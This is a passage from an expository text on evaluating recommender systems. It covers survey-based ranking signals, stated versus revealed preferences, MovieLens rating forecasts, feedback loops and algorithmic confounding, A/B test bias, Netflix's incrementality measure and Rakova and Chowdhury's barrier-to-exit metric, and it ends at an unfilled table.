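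Questions about the whole service need very large samples because ranking changes typically move broad measures, such as well-being, by less than 0.05 standard deviations. A standard deviation measures how much answers vary between people. By the usual rule of thumb, detecting a change of 0.05 standard deviations takes about 6,400 answers in each group. If 1.2% of prompts get an answer, as happened with one question on the MovieLens homepage, the company has to show more than 530,000 prompts per group.

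A recent field trial was large enough to detect such an effect. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) used a browser extension to test five ranking algorithms on Facebook, Reddit and X for six months around the 2024 US election. They randomly assigned 9,386 people to their normal feeds or to one of the algorithms, most of which were designed to reduce political hostility. None of the algorithms ranked posts by survey answers, but the team surveyed participants about their recent experiences on social media. Averaged over the five algorithms, active time rose by 0.32 minutes a day on X and fell slightly on Facebook and Reddit, while an index of reported experience fell by 0.038 SD. Judging by time spent on X alone, someone would have concluded that users were happier with the new feeds. However, the pooled index doesn't show that X in particular became less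 pleasant. Most of the fall in the index came from two algorithms, one that added news and one that added posts challenging political stereotypes.

The first survey in that trial drew 16,823 responses and the last drew 3,739. Stray and colleagues found no significant differences between the people who dropped out and those in the final sample, but survey researchers can't count on getting that result. Suppose a company surveys 1,000 heavy users and 1,000 light users about a video. 10% of the heavy users answer, and 80% of those like it. Only 2% of the light users answer, and 40% of those like it. The raw result is 88 favourable answers out of 120, or 73%. Weighting each answer by the inverse of its group's response rate gives the correct figure for the two groups together, 60%.

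Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, in *Retentive Relevance*, correct for nonresponse in surveys on a large video feed. They estimate each user's chance of answering from age, region, activity and time on the platform, and weight the answers to match. This can't correct for differences that the records don't capture. If contented users answer and annoyed users with similar records close the window, the weighted figure will still be too high.

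### Predicted answers as a ranking signal

Because no company can ask every user about every video, engineers collect a small set of answers, train a model to predict them, and use the predictions for everyone. Five of the seven platforms at the 2024 workshop used item-level surveys this way. Pinterest also names in-app surveys as a main source of its non-engagement signals, according to Search Engine Land's *Pinterest shares algorithm insights as it shifts focus to non-engagement signals*.

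The fullest public description of the method comes from Bakhshi and colleagues, who work at Meta. They asked users how likely they were to come back to the platform for similar posts, on a scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely", and trained a model on the answers, leaving out the neutral ones. Let $s(u,i)$ be the ordinary ranking score of video $i$ for user $u$, and $\hat{y}(u,i)$ the predicted probability of a favourable answer. The new score is

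$$s'(u,i) = \begin{cases} s(u,i) + \alpha & \text{if } \hat{y}(u,i) > 0.76\\ s(u,i) - \beta\,\bigl(0.38-\hat{y}(u,i)\bigr) & \text{if } \hat{y}(u,i) < 0.38\\ s(u,i) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where engineers tune $\alpha$ and $\beta$. The table works through three videos with $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\beta = 0.5$.

| Video | Ordinary score | Predicted probability of a favourable answer | New score |
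|---|---|---|---|
| Prank | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.61 |
| News clip | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| Guitar lesson | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.75 |

The predicted answers reverse the order, but they are far from certain. The team set the lower threshold for 60% precision, so users would not have marked down roughly four in ten of the videos it demotes. One platform at the workshop reported a typical correlation of 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, so the predictions explain about 4% of the variation.

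In a 14-day A/B test, the new scores raised sessions per user by 0.03%. They also reduced "not interested" clicks by 2.6% and reported content by 1.4%.

Meta has reported larger effects for Facebook Reels, its short-video feed, where it asks users how well a video matches their interests. *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) reports that when Meta's previous rules inferred from behaviour that a video matched a user's interests, the user agreed only 48.3% of the time. A model trained on survey answers raised this to 63.2%. In a test with more than 10 million users, ranking with the model increased high survey ratings by 5.4%, reduced low ones by 6.8% and raised total engagement by 5.2%. Meta also reports better retention but gives no figure for it.

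These results help fill a gap, because in 2024 Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence that ranking by item surveys improves retention. But the results come from a company describing its own product, and the tests were short or of unstated length. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) reports a similar success on another short-video platform, with more watch time and better questionnaire answers, and attributes it to "sustained user value". That test lasted seven days, which is too short to establish a lasting effect; YouTube's demotion of "trashy" videos took more than three weeks to show its benefit.

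The choice of question also determines what the company maximises. Bakhshi and colleagues compared three questions, with about 59,000 to 76,000 answers to each: how likely the user was to return, whether the video matched their interests, and whether it was worth their time. Without survey data, their model predicted correctly 78% of the time whether a user would return the next day. Adding answers to the first question raised this to 83%, while adding answers to the other two made no significant difference. The question about returning is therefore the most useful for a company that wants people to come back. But it asks users to predict their behaviour, not to judge it, and someone who regrets scrolling every evening could truthfully answer "very likely". A feed tuned to that answer could have the same faults as one tuned to engagement.

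### A Twitter feed ranked by stated preference

The company surveys don't show how different a feed would look if users' answers determined the order. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) tested this on Twitter, now X. In February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 US users. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based algorithm would have shown each person, and the researchers also retrieved the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants saw all the tweets in random order and reported what emotions each one expressed, how it made them feel, and whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

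The table shows how the tweets in the engagement feed differed from those in the chronological one, as participants judged them.

| Outcome | Difference, in SD |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in the tweet | +0.47 |
| Strength of political leaning | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards the reader's political opponents | +0.24 |
| Reader's view of those opponents | −0.17 |
| Wish to see such tweets, all topics | +0.06 |
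| Wish to see such tweets, political only | −0.18 |

Overall, users slightly preferred the tweets Twitter's algorithm chose, but they disliked its political choices. Behaviour alone would suggest a much stronger preference, because users whom Twitter had kept on a chronological feed since 2016 viewed about 38% fewer tweets a day than others.

Milli and colleagues then built a third feed from the same tweets. They gave each tweet a score of 1 if the user wanted more like it, 0 if the user was indifferent and −1 if not, and kept the ten with the highest scores, breaking ties at random. This feed was less angry and less partisan than the engagement feed, and readers felt happier. But it was less partisan mainly because it had fewer tweets from the reader's political opponents. The hostility that disappeared was mostly aimed at the reader's own side, and hostility towards opponents stayed about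 the same.

Ranking tweets by users' stated preferences can show them more from their own political side, which complicates the idea that asking people brings out their better judgment. An earlier Facebook study by Amanda Agan and colleagues had found that ranking by stated preference reduced favouritism towards people's own race or religion. People may endorse political favouritism on reflection. Breaking ties in favour of tweets without hostility towards opponents greatly reduced such hostility and avoided the extra exposure to the user's own side. However, that rule reflects the researchers' values as well as the users' answers.

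The audit's third feed drew on only about twenty tweets per person, half of them chosen by the engagement algorithm, so civil tweets from opponents may have been scarce. Participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users overall. Nobody used the third feed, so the audit doesn't show whether people would have kept coming back to it.

A common objection to stated preferences is that people describe the user they would like to be. Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia tried to address this in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), a study of 20 Americans aged 19 to 24. The participants said they wanted high-quality news but often engaged with posts from unreliable sources. The researchers asked them to arrange a feed for a fictional person instead of themselves. They chose more reliable sources than an engagement-maximising feed did, and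 considered the result more satisfying.

Asking about a fictional person removes one reason to give a flattering answer, but what people choose for someone else may differ from what they want for themselves. Kim and colleagues also deliberately excluded people whose words and behaviour matched, so their study can't show how common a mismatch is. The Twitter audit offers some evidence against the objection that people give flattering answers, since people trying to look fair-minded would be unlikely to ask for fewer tweets from their opponents.

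### Forecasts before use

Surveys after use can't cover items the user was never shown. From March 2023 to May 2024, MovieLens tried asking in advance. Its homepage showed members film titles, and members who said they had not seen a film could enter the rating they expected to give it. Chen and colleagues used the answers to test whether people can provide information about their own taste that a recommender doesn't already have.

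Earlier research gave reasons to doubt what users say they want, because people often misjudge how much they will enjoy things. In a 2009 experiment, people predicted their reaction to an event more accurately from knowing how a stranger had reacted to it than from information about the event itself. Collaborative filtering also predicts one person's reactions from other people's.

Chen and colleagues explain what a person might add by splitting the user's average opinion of a film, $\mu(u,i)$ in the magic-barrier model, into three parts:

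$$\mu(u,i) = q(i) + b(u) + m(u,i)$$

Here $q$ is the film's general appeal, $b$ is how generously the user rates, and $m$ is the match between this user and this film. If a film's general appeal is 3.5 stars, Ana usually gives 0.3 more than other people, and the match is −1, her average opinion is 2.8. A recommender with millions of ratings can estimate the first two parts well, but it can estimate the match only from ratings Ana has already given. Ana may know more about the match, for example that the trailer didn't interest her.

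The data contain 26,020 forecasts by 3,200 members. For 551 of these forecasts, made by 277 members, the member later rated the film. The study excluded ratings entered within a day of the forecast, because most of those came within half an hour, too soon for anyone to have watched a film. It compared the forecasts with the site's own predictions and with three recommenders trained for the purpose. One used matrix factorisation, one used the member's ratings of similar films, and the third combined all the machine predictions with facts about the film and the member. All three used the member's ratings up to the moment of the forecast.

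| Source of the prediction | Correlation with the later rating | Average error, in stars | Pairs of films in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member's own forecast | 0.69 | 0.61 | 72% |
| Combined model | 0.59 | 0.72 | 66% |
| Similar films | 0.56 | 0.73 | 67% |
| Matrix factorisation | 0.54 | 0.73 | 64% |
| MovieLens | 0.34 | 0.84 | 56% |

A correlation of 1 means that predictions and ratings rise together in a perfect straight line, and 0 means that they have no linear relationship. The members' forecasts had the highest correlation and the smallest error. Members knew more than which films were generally good, because their forecasts were also best at predicting the part of the rating that the averages for the film and the member didn't explain, with a correlation of 0.63 against at most 0.47 for the machines.

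Their forecasts also improved the best machine prediction. Adding them to the combined model cut its mean squared error by 26%, from 0.921 to 0.685, on members it had not been trained on. The gain held when the researchers trained the model on forecasts made before mid-August 2023 and tested it on later ones. Adding the machine predictions to the members' forecasts brought no clear improvement over the forecasts alone. A member's earlier forecasts about other films could not replace the current one, so a service has to keep asking.

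The advantage is less clear for ranking, which is what recommenders mostly do. Only 77 members later gave different ratings to at least two films. Their forecasts ordered more pairs of films correctly than the trained recommenders did, but the difference could be due to chance. When at least 90 days passed between forecast and rating, the trained recommenders ordered the films better, although this comparison includes only 27 members.

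Machines also predicted ratings as well as or better than members did for old films with many ratings. In 238 cases, a member said they had not seen a film, but the site's records showed they had rated it at least a month earlier, typically about four years earlier. The members' forecasts had a correlation of 0.67 with those old ratings, compared with 0.70 for matrix factorisation and 0.73 for the similar-films model. Asking therefore seems most useful for less popular films and unfamiliar genres, where the models have little data.

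#### Anchoring

People's estimates tend to shift towards a number they have just seen, an effect called anchoring. MovieLens displays predicted ratings throughout the site, but members seldom copied them into their forecasts. A forecast matched the site's prediction, rounded to the nearest half star, 14.9% of the time, compared with 13.1% when the researchers randomly paired a member's forecasts with predictions for other films. Forecasts differed from predictions by 1.17 stars on average. For films that had not appeared in a member's recorded recommendation lists, members' forecasts still performed much better than the algorithms'.

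A forecast could also anchor the later rating, since someone who has predicted 4 stars may feel inclined to give 4. Anchoring can't have affected the old ratings, which users entered years before the forecasts. The correlation for those ratings is 0.67, close to the 0.69 in the main sample, so anchoring can't account for most of the forecasts' accuracy.

#### The cost of asking

MovieLens showed the question 3.0 million times, and members left 98.8% of the prompts unanswered. The site needed about 105 prompts to get each forecast, even though its members are film enthusiasts. A commercial service might need more, and the prompts take up space that it could use for recommendations.

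Only 2% of the forecasts led to a rating, and these weren't a random sample. Members later rated 10.2% of the films they expected to give five stars but only 0.6% of those they expected to give one. To correct for this, Chen and colleagues gave more weight to the kinds of forecast that rarely led to a rating. For reasonably popular films, the weighted correlation between forecasts and ratings was 0.75 for members and 0.53 for matrix factorisation. The correction assumes that the recorded variables capture everything that links a member's decision to rate a film with the rating. The study measured only accuracy. Nobody has yet randomly assigned members to be asked for forecasts or not and compared how much they enjoyed the resulting recommendations.

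### Reflection during use

A system can reduce the burden on users by asking only when it is unsure. *Compass* (Barua, Wang and Zhang, 2026) describes a browser extension that does this on YouTube Shorts. A user writes a preference, such as "see more scientific fun facts" or "avoid video games", and a language model turns it into a list of relevant kinds of video. The extension compares each upcoming video with the list. When the match is uncertain, it asks the user whether the video belongs and revises the list accordingly. It also suggests new preferences, for instance when someone watches several gaming clips and then dislikes one.

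Compass then has to change a feed that YouTube controls. If fewer than 6% of the videos in the past 48 hours match something the user wants more of, Compass searches for suitable videos and plays and likes them in a background tab. This turns the user's stated preference into the kind of evidence YouTube's algorithm uses. But the simulated views and likes also enter the log, where they would mislead anyone who later treated it as a record of what the user chose to watch. Compass can also insert videos directly into the feed and remove unwanted ones before they appear.

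The researchers tested Compass for ten days with 15 people. Eight used the full system. The other seven used a version without prompts and had to open a separate page to change their preferences or realign the feed.

| Measure | Compass | Version without prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Changes to existing preferences, per person | 11.5 | 0.14 |
| Videos that matched a "see more" preference | 49.3% | 20.3% |
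| Watch time spent on those videos | 58.7% | 21.0% |
| Usability score, out of 100 | 84.1 | 83.2 |

One person without prompts forgot that the system existed. Compass users felt more in control of their feeds, and the prompts did not make the system noticeably harder to use. However, they did not report significantly more purposeful scrolling or time well spent, and Compass was no better at keeping out content that users wanted to avoid. With 15 participants, the study could have missed such effects. Barua and colleagues recruited through personal contacts at a university and describe their results as suggestive. Users also may not have been glad to have watched a feed that matched what they wrote, and most of their preferences were about topics rather than habits such as watching for too long.

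How a system asks can matter as much as how often. *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026) compared feeds built from interviews about what people wanted with a baseline feed. Participants preferred the interview-based feed 48% of the time and the baseline 29%, with the rest neutral. When participants specified their preferences through a structured manual process instead, 33% preferred the resulting feed and 28% the baseline. People may need help working out what they want before they can state it. An interviewer's questions could also shape the answer, especially if the person had no preference beforehand.

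### What answers and behaviour each measure

Asking users can establish whether they endorse what they did, why they did it, and what they expect from something they haven't tried. A log can show that one viewer spent an hour on guitar lessons and another spent an hour on prank videos, but not that the first was pleased and the second regretted it. It also doesn't show that a bad trailer put someone off a film.

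Behavioural data show what people choose when they have to spend time or money, whereas people can say they want more documentaries without having to watch any. The data also cover the many users who never answer a survey, and can reveal habits that people don't notice or won't admit. Because behaviour is logged continuously, a change of routine can show up in the week it happens, while a survey may not reach that user for months.

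Survey ratings are informative when they disagree with session length. Long sessions with poor ratings suggest that the content is hard to stop watching, and short sessions with good ratings suggest that people got what they came for. But the recommender usually selects both the videos people watch and the ones surveys ask about. If months of horror recommendations have given Ana a taste for horror, her viewing and her answers will agree, and neither will show how she came to like it.

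## Treating the user and the algorithm as one system

To find out how Ana came to like horror, an evaluator has to follow Ana and the recommender together. *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) models the user and the recommender as a loop in which recommendations can change what the user wants and the user's responses change what the system recommends next. Rakova and Chowdhury used this loop to argue for hybrid metrics.

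### The interaction loop

Three of the loop's quantities are already familiar: the user's interest $\mu_t$, the recommended items $a_t$ and the feedback $c_t$. The fourth is the model $\Theta_t$, which holds the system's current estimates of what the user likes. In each round $t$, the model picks the items and the user responds. Both the user's interest and the model then change:

$$a_t = r(\Theta_t), \qquad c_t \sim g(\mu_t, a_t), \qquad \mu_{t+1} = h(\mu_t, a_t, c_t), \qquad \Theta_{t+1} = k(\Theta_t, a_t, c_t)$$

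The symbol $\sim$ means that feedback is partly a matter of chance.

This example simplifies the rules in Jiang and colleagues' model. Ana's service recommends one film per round, from the genre with the highest estimated interest. The probability that she clicks is $1/(1+e^{-\mu})$, where $\mu$ is her interest in the genre, so an interest of 0 gives a 50% chance. A click raises her interest in the genre by 0.4, and ignoring the film lowers it by 0.4. The service's model adjusts its estimate by the same amounts. At the start, Ana slightly prefers documentaries, but the model's estimates have the opposite order. The table shows what happens if she clicks in both rounds.

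| | Start | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's estimate for horror | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.3 |
| Model's estimate for documentaries | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Ana's interest in horror | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Ana's interest in documentaries | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Chance that she clicks on a horror film | 55% | 65% | 73% |

The service recommends horror both times. The model was wrong at first that Ana preferred horror, but its recommendation led her to click on a horror film, and after that one click she did prefer the genre. This outcome depended partly on chance, because there was a 45% probability that Ana would ignore the first film. If she had, the estimate for horror would have fallen to 0.1 and the service would have recommended a documentary next.

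Jiang and colleagues call a loop degenerate if the user's interest eventually moves arbitrarily far from where it started:

$$\limsup_{t\to\infty} \lVert \mu_t - \mu_0 \rVert = \infty$$

In a degenerate loop, the user ends up almost always clicking on some kinds of item or almost never clicking on others. An "oracle" model that knew the user's interest exactly sped up this degeneration, while a less accurate model, more random recommendations or a growing pool of candidate items slowed it down. These results assume that clicking on something increases interest in it. If Ana tired of horror after a few films, the loop might reverse.

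### Who supervises whom

Rakova and Chowdhury compare the loop with human supervisory control, a theory from human factors engineering associated with Thomas Sheridan. In supervisory control, a person gives occasional instructions to a computer, which runs a process by itself and reports back. The supervisor plans, programs the computer, monitors it, intervenes when necessary, and learns from the experience. Engineers have applied the theory to aircraft, chemical plants and robots.

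Rakova and Chowdhury found that they could draw the recommendation loop in two ways, both consistent with the four equations. In the first, the user supervises the model, with the recommendations as the display and the user's feedback as the controls. In the second, the model supervises the user, with the feedback as the display and the recommendations as the controls, which act on the user's interest.

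That result is limited because the arrows in such a diagram show only what influences what, not who has a goal or the authority to pursue it. Sheridan's list of tasks is more informative. Ana can intervene by leaving, and she learns from experience, but most services give her few ways to state a plan. The model monitors every click and updates itself, but its goal comes from the company, so neither fully fits the role of supervisor. This ambiguity matters for evaluation because a high click rate may mean that the model has learned what Ana likes or that she is following its recommendations.

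### How the loop distorts ordinary tests

Suppose a researcher hides Ana's second click and tests whether the model can predict it. The model will succeed because it recommended the film she clicked on. Mancino and colleagues list feedback loops among the things offline evaluation neglects.

Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, named the problem algorithmic confounding. Logged behaviour reflects both what people like and what earlier recommendations showed them, and a platform that ignores the recommendations can't separate the two. Chaney and colleagues simulated communities of 100 users whose tastes never changed. In each round, ten new items arrived and each user chose one item based on its position in the list and a nearly accurate estimate of its utility. They compared four common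 types of recommender with one that recommended at random and an ideal one that had access to every user's utility. The recommenders trained only once, after 50 rounds, in some runs and retrained in every round after the tenth in others.

The main outcome was how far similar users ended up consuming the same things. If $D_u$ and $D_v$ are the sets of items that two users have consumed, their overlap is the Jaccard index:

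$$J_{uv} = \frac{|D_u \cap D_v|}{|D_u \cup D_v|}$$

For example, if Ana and Ben have each watched ten films, five of them the same, the index is 5/15, or 0.33. When the recommender was trained only once, overlap rose a little above its level under ideal recommendations and then fell back. With constant retraining, it kept rising for all four common types of recommender, without a matching gain in utility. Users who got less utility also tended to be more homogenised.

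Chaney and colleagues also conclude that testing on logs from a deployed recommender should favour new recommenders that resemble that recommender, though those simulations don't examine this directly. MovieLens, for instance, uses collaborative filtering, so collaborative filtering should score well on MovieLens data.

*Do recommender systems benefit users?* (Yeung, 2018) simulated the effect on test scores. Each of 2,000 users had one taste, and each of 100 products matched one taste. Users sometimes picked a matching product themselves and otherwise took whatever the recommender suggested. The recommender saw only their purchases. Because Yeung had assigned the tastes, the study could compare the recommender's real accuracy with its score on a conventional test, which used purchases hidden from the recommender. Both were measured by AUC, the probability that a correct product ranks above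 a random one, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

When users rarely chose for themselves, the real AUC was about 0.5, but the conventional test gave a much higher figure because users had bought what the algorithm recommended, which made their purchases easy for it to predict. As they chose for themselves more often, the conventional score fell and the real accuracy rose, until the two agreed. Yeung repeated the simulation with MovieLens data, treating films a person rated 3 or higher as matching their taste. The conventional score was again highest when real accuracy was lowest.

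These simulated users accept every recommendation, however unsuitable, so the simulation probably exaggerates the effect. Yeung also found that giving double weight to products users had picked for themselves made the recommendations accurate with fewer independent choices. A log is therefore more useful if it records how the user came to each item.

### What later studies found

Real data support the claim about testing. Jadidinejad, Macdonald and Ounis (2021), in *The Simpson's Paradox in the Offline Evaluation of Recommendation Systems*, used two datasets, Yahoo! and Coat, that include feedback on items chosen at random rather than by the deployed system. They ranked many recommenders with an ordinary test, then compared that ranking with one based on the random items. A very small minority of heavily promoted items distorted the ordinary test enough to hide or reverse trends that held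 for most of the data. Grouping the records by estimated exposure before scoring improved agreement with the random-item ranking (measured by Kendall's tau) by 14% on Yahoo! and 40% on Coat.

The homogenisation result is less secure. *T-RECS* (2021) and *Simulation as Experiment* (Winecoff, Sun and colleagues, 2021) describe the same replication, by a group at Princeton. *T-RECS* reports 400 runs for each recommender, with results qualitatively similar to the original. But *Simulation as Experiment* explains that the group had at first misread one detail. Chaney and colleagues had paired each user with the most similar other user according to the recommender's estimates, while the replicators paired users by their true preferences. That one-line difference, in hundreds of lines of code, made matrix factorisation and content filtering homogenise users less than the ideal recommender did.

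Winecoff and colleagues consider both definitions reasonable. The original may bias results towards more overlap, since it pairs users whom the system already treats alike. But when Chaney and colleagues avoided this problem by pairing users at random, all four common recommenders still produced more overlap than the ideal one. The finding that recommenders make the whole population more alike therefore doesn't depend on the disputed pairing, though it comes from a simulation.

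Offline scores still have some value despite the loop. In *Do Offline Metrics Predict Online Performance in Recommender Systems?*, Krauth, Dean and colleagues (2020) tested eleven recommenders in six simulated environments. In one environment, repeated exposure both changed users' tastes and bored them. Recommenders with better offline scores generally went on to recommend items that users rated more highly, although further improvements in offline scores brought smaller gains. The study also partly supports the critics, because the researchers drew their offline data uniformly at random, which removes the bias that a deployed recommender introduces. The result suggests that a company could trust its offline tests more if it collected some random data.

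Offline evaluation also has a more practical defence. *Identifying Offline Metrics that Predict Online Impact* (2025) reports a large experiment on the shopping site OTTO in which recall (the share of relevant items that reach the top 20) multiplied by a new offline metric, OD@20, predicted the number of units sold. A company can thus find offline scores that predict its sales, but predicting sales doesn't establish that customers got what they wanted.

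### A definition and a test

Rakova and Chowdhury asked for metrics at the level of the interaction but didn't define them exactly. The loop makes a definition possible. Let $U$ stand for the user's current interest and the way they respond to recommendations, and let $A$ stand for the algorithm. Keep the log of past behaviour the same throughout. The test of a metric $M(U,A)$ then has two steps:

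1. Hold the user fixed and change the algorithm.
2. Hold the algorithm fixed and change the user.

The value of a hybrid metric must be able to change in both steps. This is necessary but not quite sufficient, because someone could add the user's age to the algorithm's running time and get a number that passes. A true hybrid metric also has to register that the same change of algorithm affects different users differently. For at least some users $U$ and $U'$ and algorithms $A$ and $A'$,

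$$M(U,A) - M(U,A') \neq M(U',A) - M(U',A')$$

Any metric that satisfies this condition also passes both steps.

Suppose Ana and Ben have identical past ratings, but Ben has since come to like horror much more. One algorithm recommends horror films to both of them, and another recommends documentaries to both.

| Metric | Ana, horror | Ana, documentaries | Ben, horror | Ben, documentaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
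| RMSE on the old log | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| Diversity of the list | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Click rate | 55% | 60% | 80% | 30% |

RMSE fails the second step because it changes with the algorithm and with a person's old ratings, but not with how that person responds to the new recommendations. List diversity fails for the same reason. Both formulas can pass with different data. An RMSE computed from ratings that Ana and Ben give after seeing the new lists would depend on both the user and the algorithm. So would the diversity of later lists, once the algorithm had learned from their clicks. Whether a metric is hybrid therefore depends on how the evaluator collects the data as well as on the formula.

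The click rate passes both steps and the stricter condition, since moving from horror to documentaries raises it by 5 points for Ana and lowers it by 50 for Ben. Real engagement data also vary with how the system serves items. In *When Category Means Move*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared ordinary recommendations on Kuaishou with videos the platform inserted at random, covering the same 12,472 users and 5,486 videos in both sets. The average watch ratio, capped at 1, was 0.336 for ordinary recommendations and 0.133 for random ones. The difference suggests that viewing depends heavily on which video reaches which person, though it isn't a clean causal effect because a given user did not necessarily see the same video both ways. The ranking of content categories was more stable, with seven of the top ten the same in both sets.

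The click rate is hybrid by this definition, but that doesn't make it a good measure of whether a recommender serves its users. In the two-round example, Ana's chance of clicking on horror rose from 55% to 73% because her interest changed. A model that had discovered a genre she already liked that much would have produced the same 73%. Rakova and Chowdhury want a metric to register changes in preference, so the click rate alone is not enough for their purpose.

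A randomised comparison, such as an A/B test, measures the difference between two algorithms. Switching from horror to documentaries would raise clicks by 5 points if every user were like Ana, and lower them by 50 if every user were like Ben. The result therefore depends on both the algorithms and the users, as a measure of the whole system should. With equal numbers of each kind of user, clicks would fall by 22.5 points on average, which hides the small gain among users like Ana. Randomisation also doesn't make an unsuitable outcome suitable, since comparing the diversity of the first lists would still not measure how people respond.

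### A hard case from Netflix

Netflix has gone further than most companies in measuring the causal effects of its recommender. In *Beyond Raw Engagement*, Guo, Tong and colleagues (2026) ask how much engagement the service would lose if it removed a title and the recommender substituted the next-best one. They call this loss the title's incrementality. If a blockbuster has a click rate of 12% in the top position and its replacement would get 11%, its incrementality there is 1 percentage point. A niche film with a click rate of 8% whose replacement would get 3% has a higher incrementality, 5 points, despite its lower click rate.

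The estimate relies on an exploration module that selects some items partly at random and records the probability of each selection. Engineers use these records to simulate a recommender without the title. They give more weight to selections that were unlikely, much as in the correction for missing ratings. With $V_k$ for the weighted average reward at position $k$ and $w_k$ for the weight of that position,

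$$\text{Incrementality} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k \bigl(V_k^{\text{with}} - V_k^{\text{without}}\bigr)$$

Many recommenders work in several stages, and an early stage may eliminate a title before the final ranking. For these systems, Guo and colleagues multiply the title's gain when it is eligible for the final ranking, called irreplaceability, by the probability that it is eligible, called universality. A niche film that adds 5 points but is eligible on only 10% of visits scores 0.5, while a blockbuster that adds 1 point and is eligible on 80% scores 0.8.

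Netflix checked the method against 11 A/B tests in which it removed rows of titles from the homepage. The estimates explained 82% of the variation in the measured loss of engagement ($R^2 = 0.82$). Eleven tests are a small sample, but the result is direct evidence that the method can predict the effect of a removal. The framework has also been useful for debugging, since a sudden fall in one title's incrementality led engineers to discover that the system was misattributing some of its training labels.

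Incrementality qualifies as a hybrid metric because it depends on both the recommender, which chooses the substitute title, and the users, who respond to it. But the reward in the formula is a click, another form of engagement, or retention. Kleinberg and colleagues' model shows why this matters, since a series with a strong pull would have high incrementality if removing it shortened people's sessions, even if they regretted the extra hours. The framework is therefore better than a raw click rate at measuring what a recommendation causes, but no better at measuring whether users benefit.

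Netflix could use survey answers as the reward without changing the formula. The result would estimate how much reported satisfaction a title adds, subject to the usual problems with surveys. It still wouldn't measure a title's quality in isolation, which Guo and colleagues want to separate from the model's behaviour. Two nearly identical hits could each have an incrementality close to zero because either can replace the other, even though users would miss them if both disappeared.

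### Whether an A/B test is enough

If a randomised comparison passes the test, a company would be largely right to say that it already has a hybrid metric. A long A/B test that measured something users value would address much of Rakova and Chowdhury's complaint, and a new metric that ignored such evidence would be worse. However, the feedback loop can also distort A/B tests.

An A/B test usually gives the new system to a small group while the old one continues to shape everything around it. Zheng and Zhao (2025), in *Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments*, who work at the games platform Roblox, define the resulting error. If $\rho$ is the share of users with the new system, $\tau_{\text{exp}}(\rho)$ the effect in the test and $\tau^{*}$ the effect of a full launch,

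$$\text{Bias}(\rho) = \tau_{\text{exp}}(\rho) - \tau^{*}$$

For example, if a new system raises playing time by 1% in a test on 5% of users but by 3% after launch, the test's bias is −2 percentage points. The test may understate the gain because the new system learns mostly from data the old one generated, or because creators have no reason yet to adapt their work to it. A multiplayer game may also need more players than a small test group can supply.

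Zheng and Zhao report that a redesigned thumbnail format made no significant difference in tests before each of two launches, but that results improved after both. They also report that changes to ranking algorithms did better after launch than before. They give no figures, and a comparison over time can pick up unrelated changes, so these cases are suggestive at most. Among other checks, they propose increasing the new system's share to 50% to see whether the measured effect grows.

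The error can also favour the new system. In *Confounding is a Pervasive Problem in Real World Recommender Systems*, Merkov, Rohde and colleagues (2025) at the advertising company Criteo simulated a test in which both systems trained on a shared log. System A used one fact about each user and system B used two. Suppose B has learned to show documentaries mainly at weekends, when people click more on everything. A doesn't use the day of the week, so it learns from the shared log that documentaries are unusually attractive and recommends them too often. In the simulation, A's click rate was reduced throughout the test, so B's advantage looked larger than it was. Training each system on its own log solved the problem but left each with less data.

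Even an unbiased A/B test needs an outcome to compare. Suppose the chef who became a teacher wants the service to stop recommending cookery programmes. A company could randomly assign such users to two recommenders to see which adapts sooner, but it would first need a way to score how much effort the change takes. Rakova and Chowdhury proposed the barrier to exit as a measure of this effort.

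## The barrier to exit

The barrier to exit is the effort it takes to make a system recognise a changed preference. Rakova and Chowdhury calculate it separately for each category of item, such as horror films, and average the results to get a number for the whole recommender. They propose that a recommender with a lower average lets its users change their preferences more readily. The calculation needs only a user's ratings and some information about the items, so anyone with a public dataset can do it, but it is much less clear whether the result measures effort.

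### From ratings to a barrier

The calculation starts with a score for each category in each period, say a month. Let $n$ be the number of films the user rated in period $t$, $r_{tj}$ the rating of film $j$, and $m^i_{tj}$ the relevance of that film to category $i$, on a scale from 0 to 1. The category score is

$$c_t^i = \sum_{j=1}^{n} m_{tj}^i\, r_{tj}$$

Suppose Ana rates three films in a month. She gives 5 stars to a slasher film with a horror relevance of 0.9, 4 stars to a ghost comedy with a relevance of 0.5, and 3 stars to a family drama with a relevance of 0.1. Her horror score for the month is (5 × 0.9) + (4 × 0.5) + (3 × 0.1) = 6.8. Rakova and Chowdhury call this number her revealed preference for the category.

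The next step sets an upper threshold $X$ and a lower threshold $Y$ from the user's recent scores, using a window that reaches back $\nu$ periods:

$$X_t^i = \text{mean}(c_{t-\nu}^i,\dots,c_t^i) + 2\,\text{sd}(c_{t-\nu}^i,\dots,c_t^i)$$

$$Y_t^i = \text{mean}(c_{t-\nu}^i,\dots,c_t^i) - 2\,\text{sd}(c_{t-\nu}^i,\dots,c_t^i)$$

Here sd is the standard deviation. If Ana's horror scores have alternated between 6 and 10, their mean is 8 and their standard deviation is 2, so the thresholds are 12 and 4. If her documentary scores have alternated between 4.5 and 9.5, the thresholds are 12 and 2. The method then averages the thresholds over all categories, which gives Ana one upper threshold of 12 and one lower threshold of 3.

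A user exits a category when its score falls from above the upper threshold in period $t_x$ to below the lower threshold in period $t_y$. The barrier to exit is the sum of the category scores in between. The thresholds normally change from month to month, but the example keeps them fixed.

| Month | Ana's horror score | Position |
|---|---|---|
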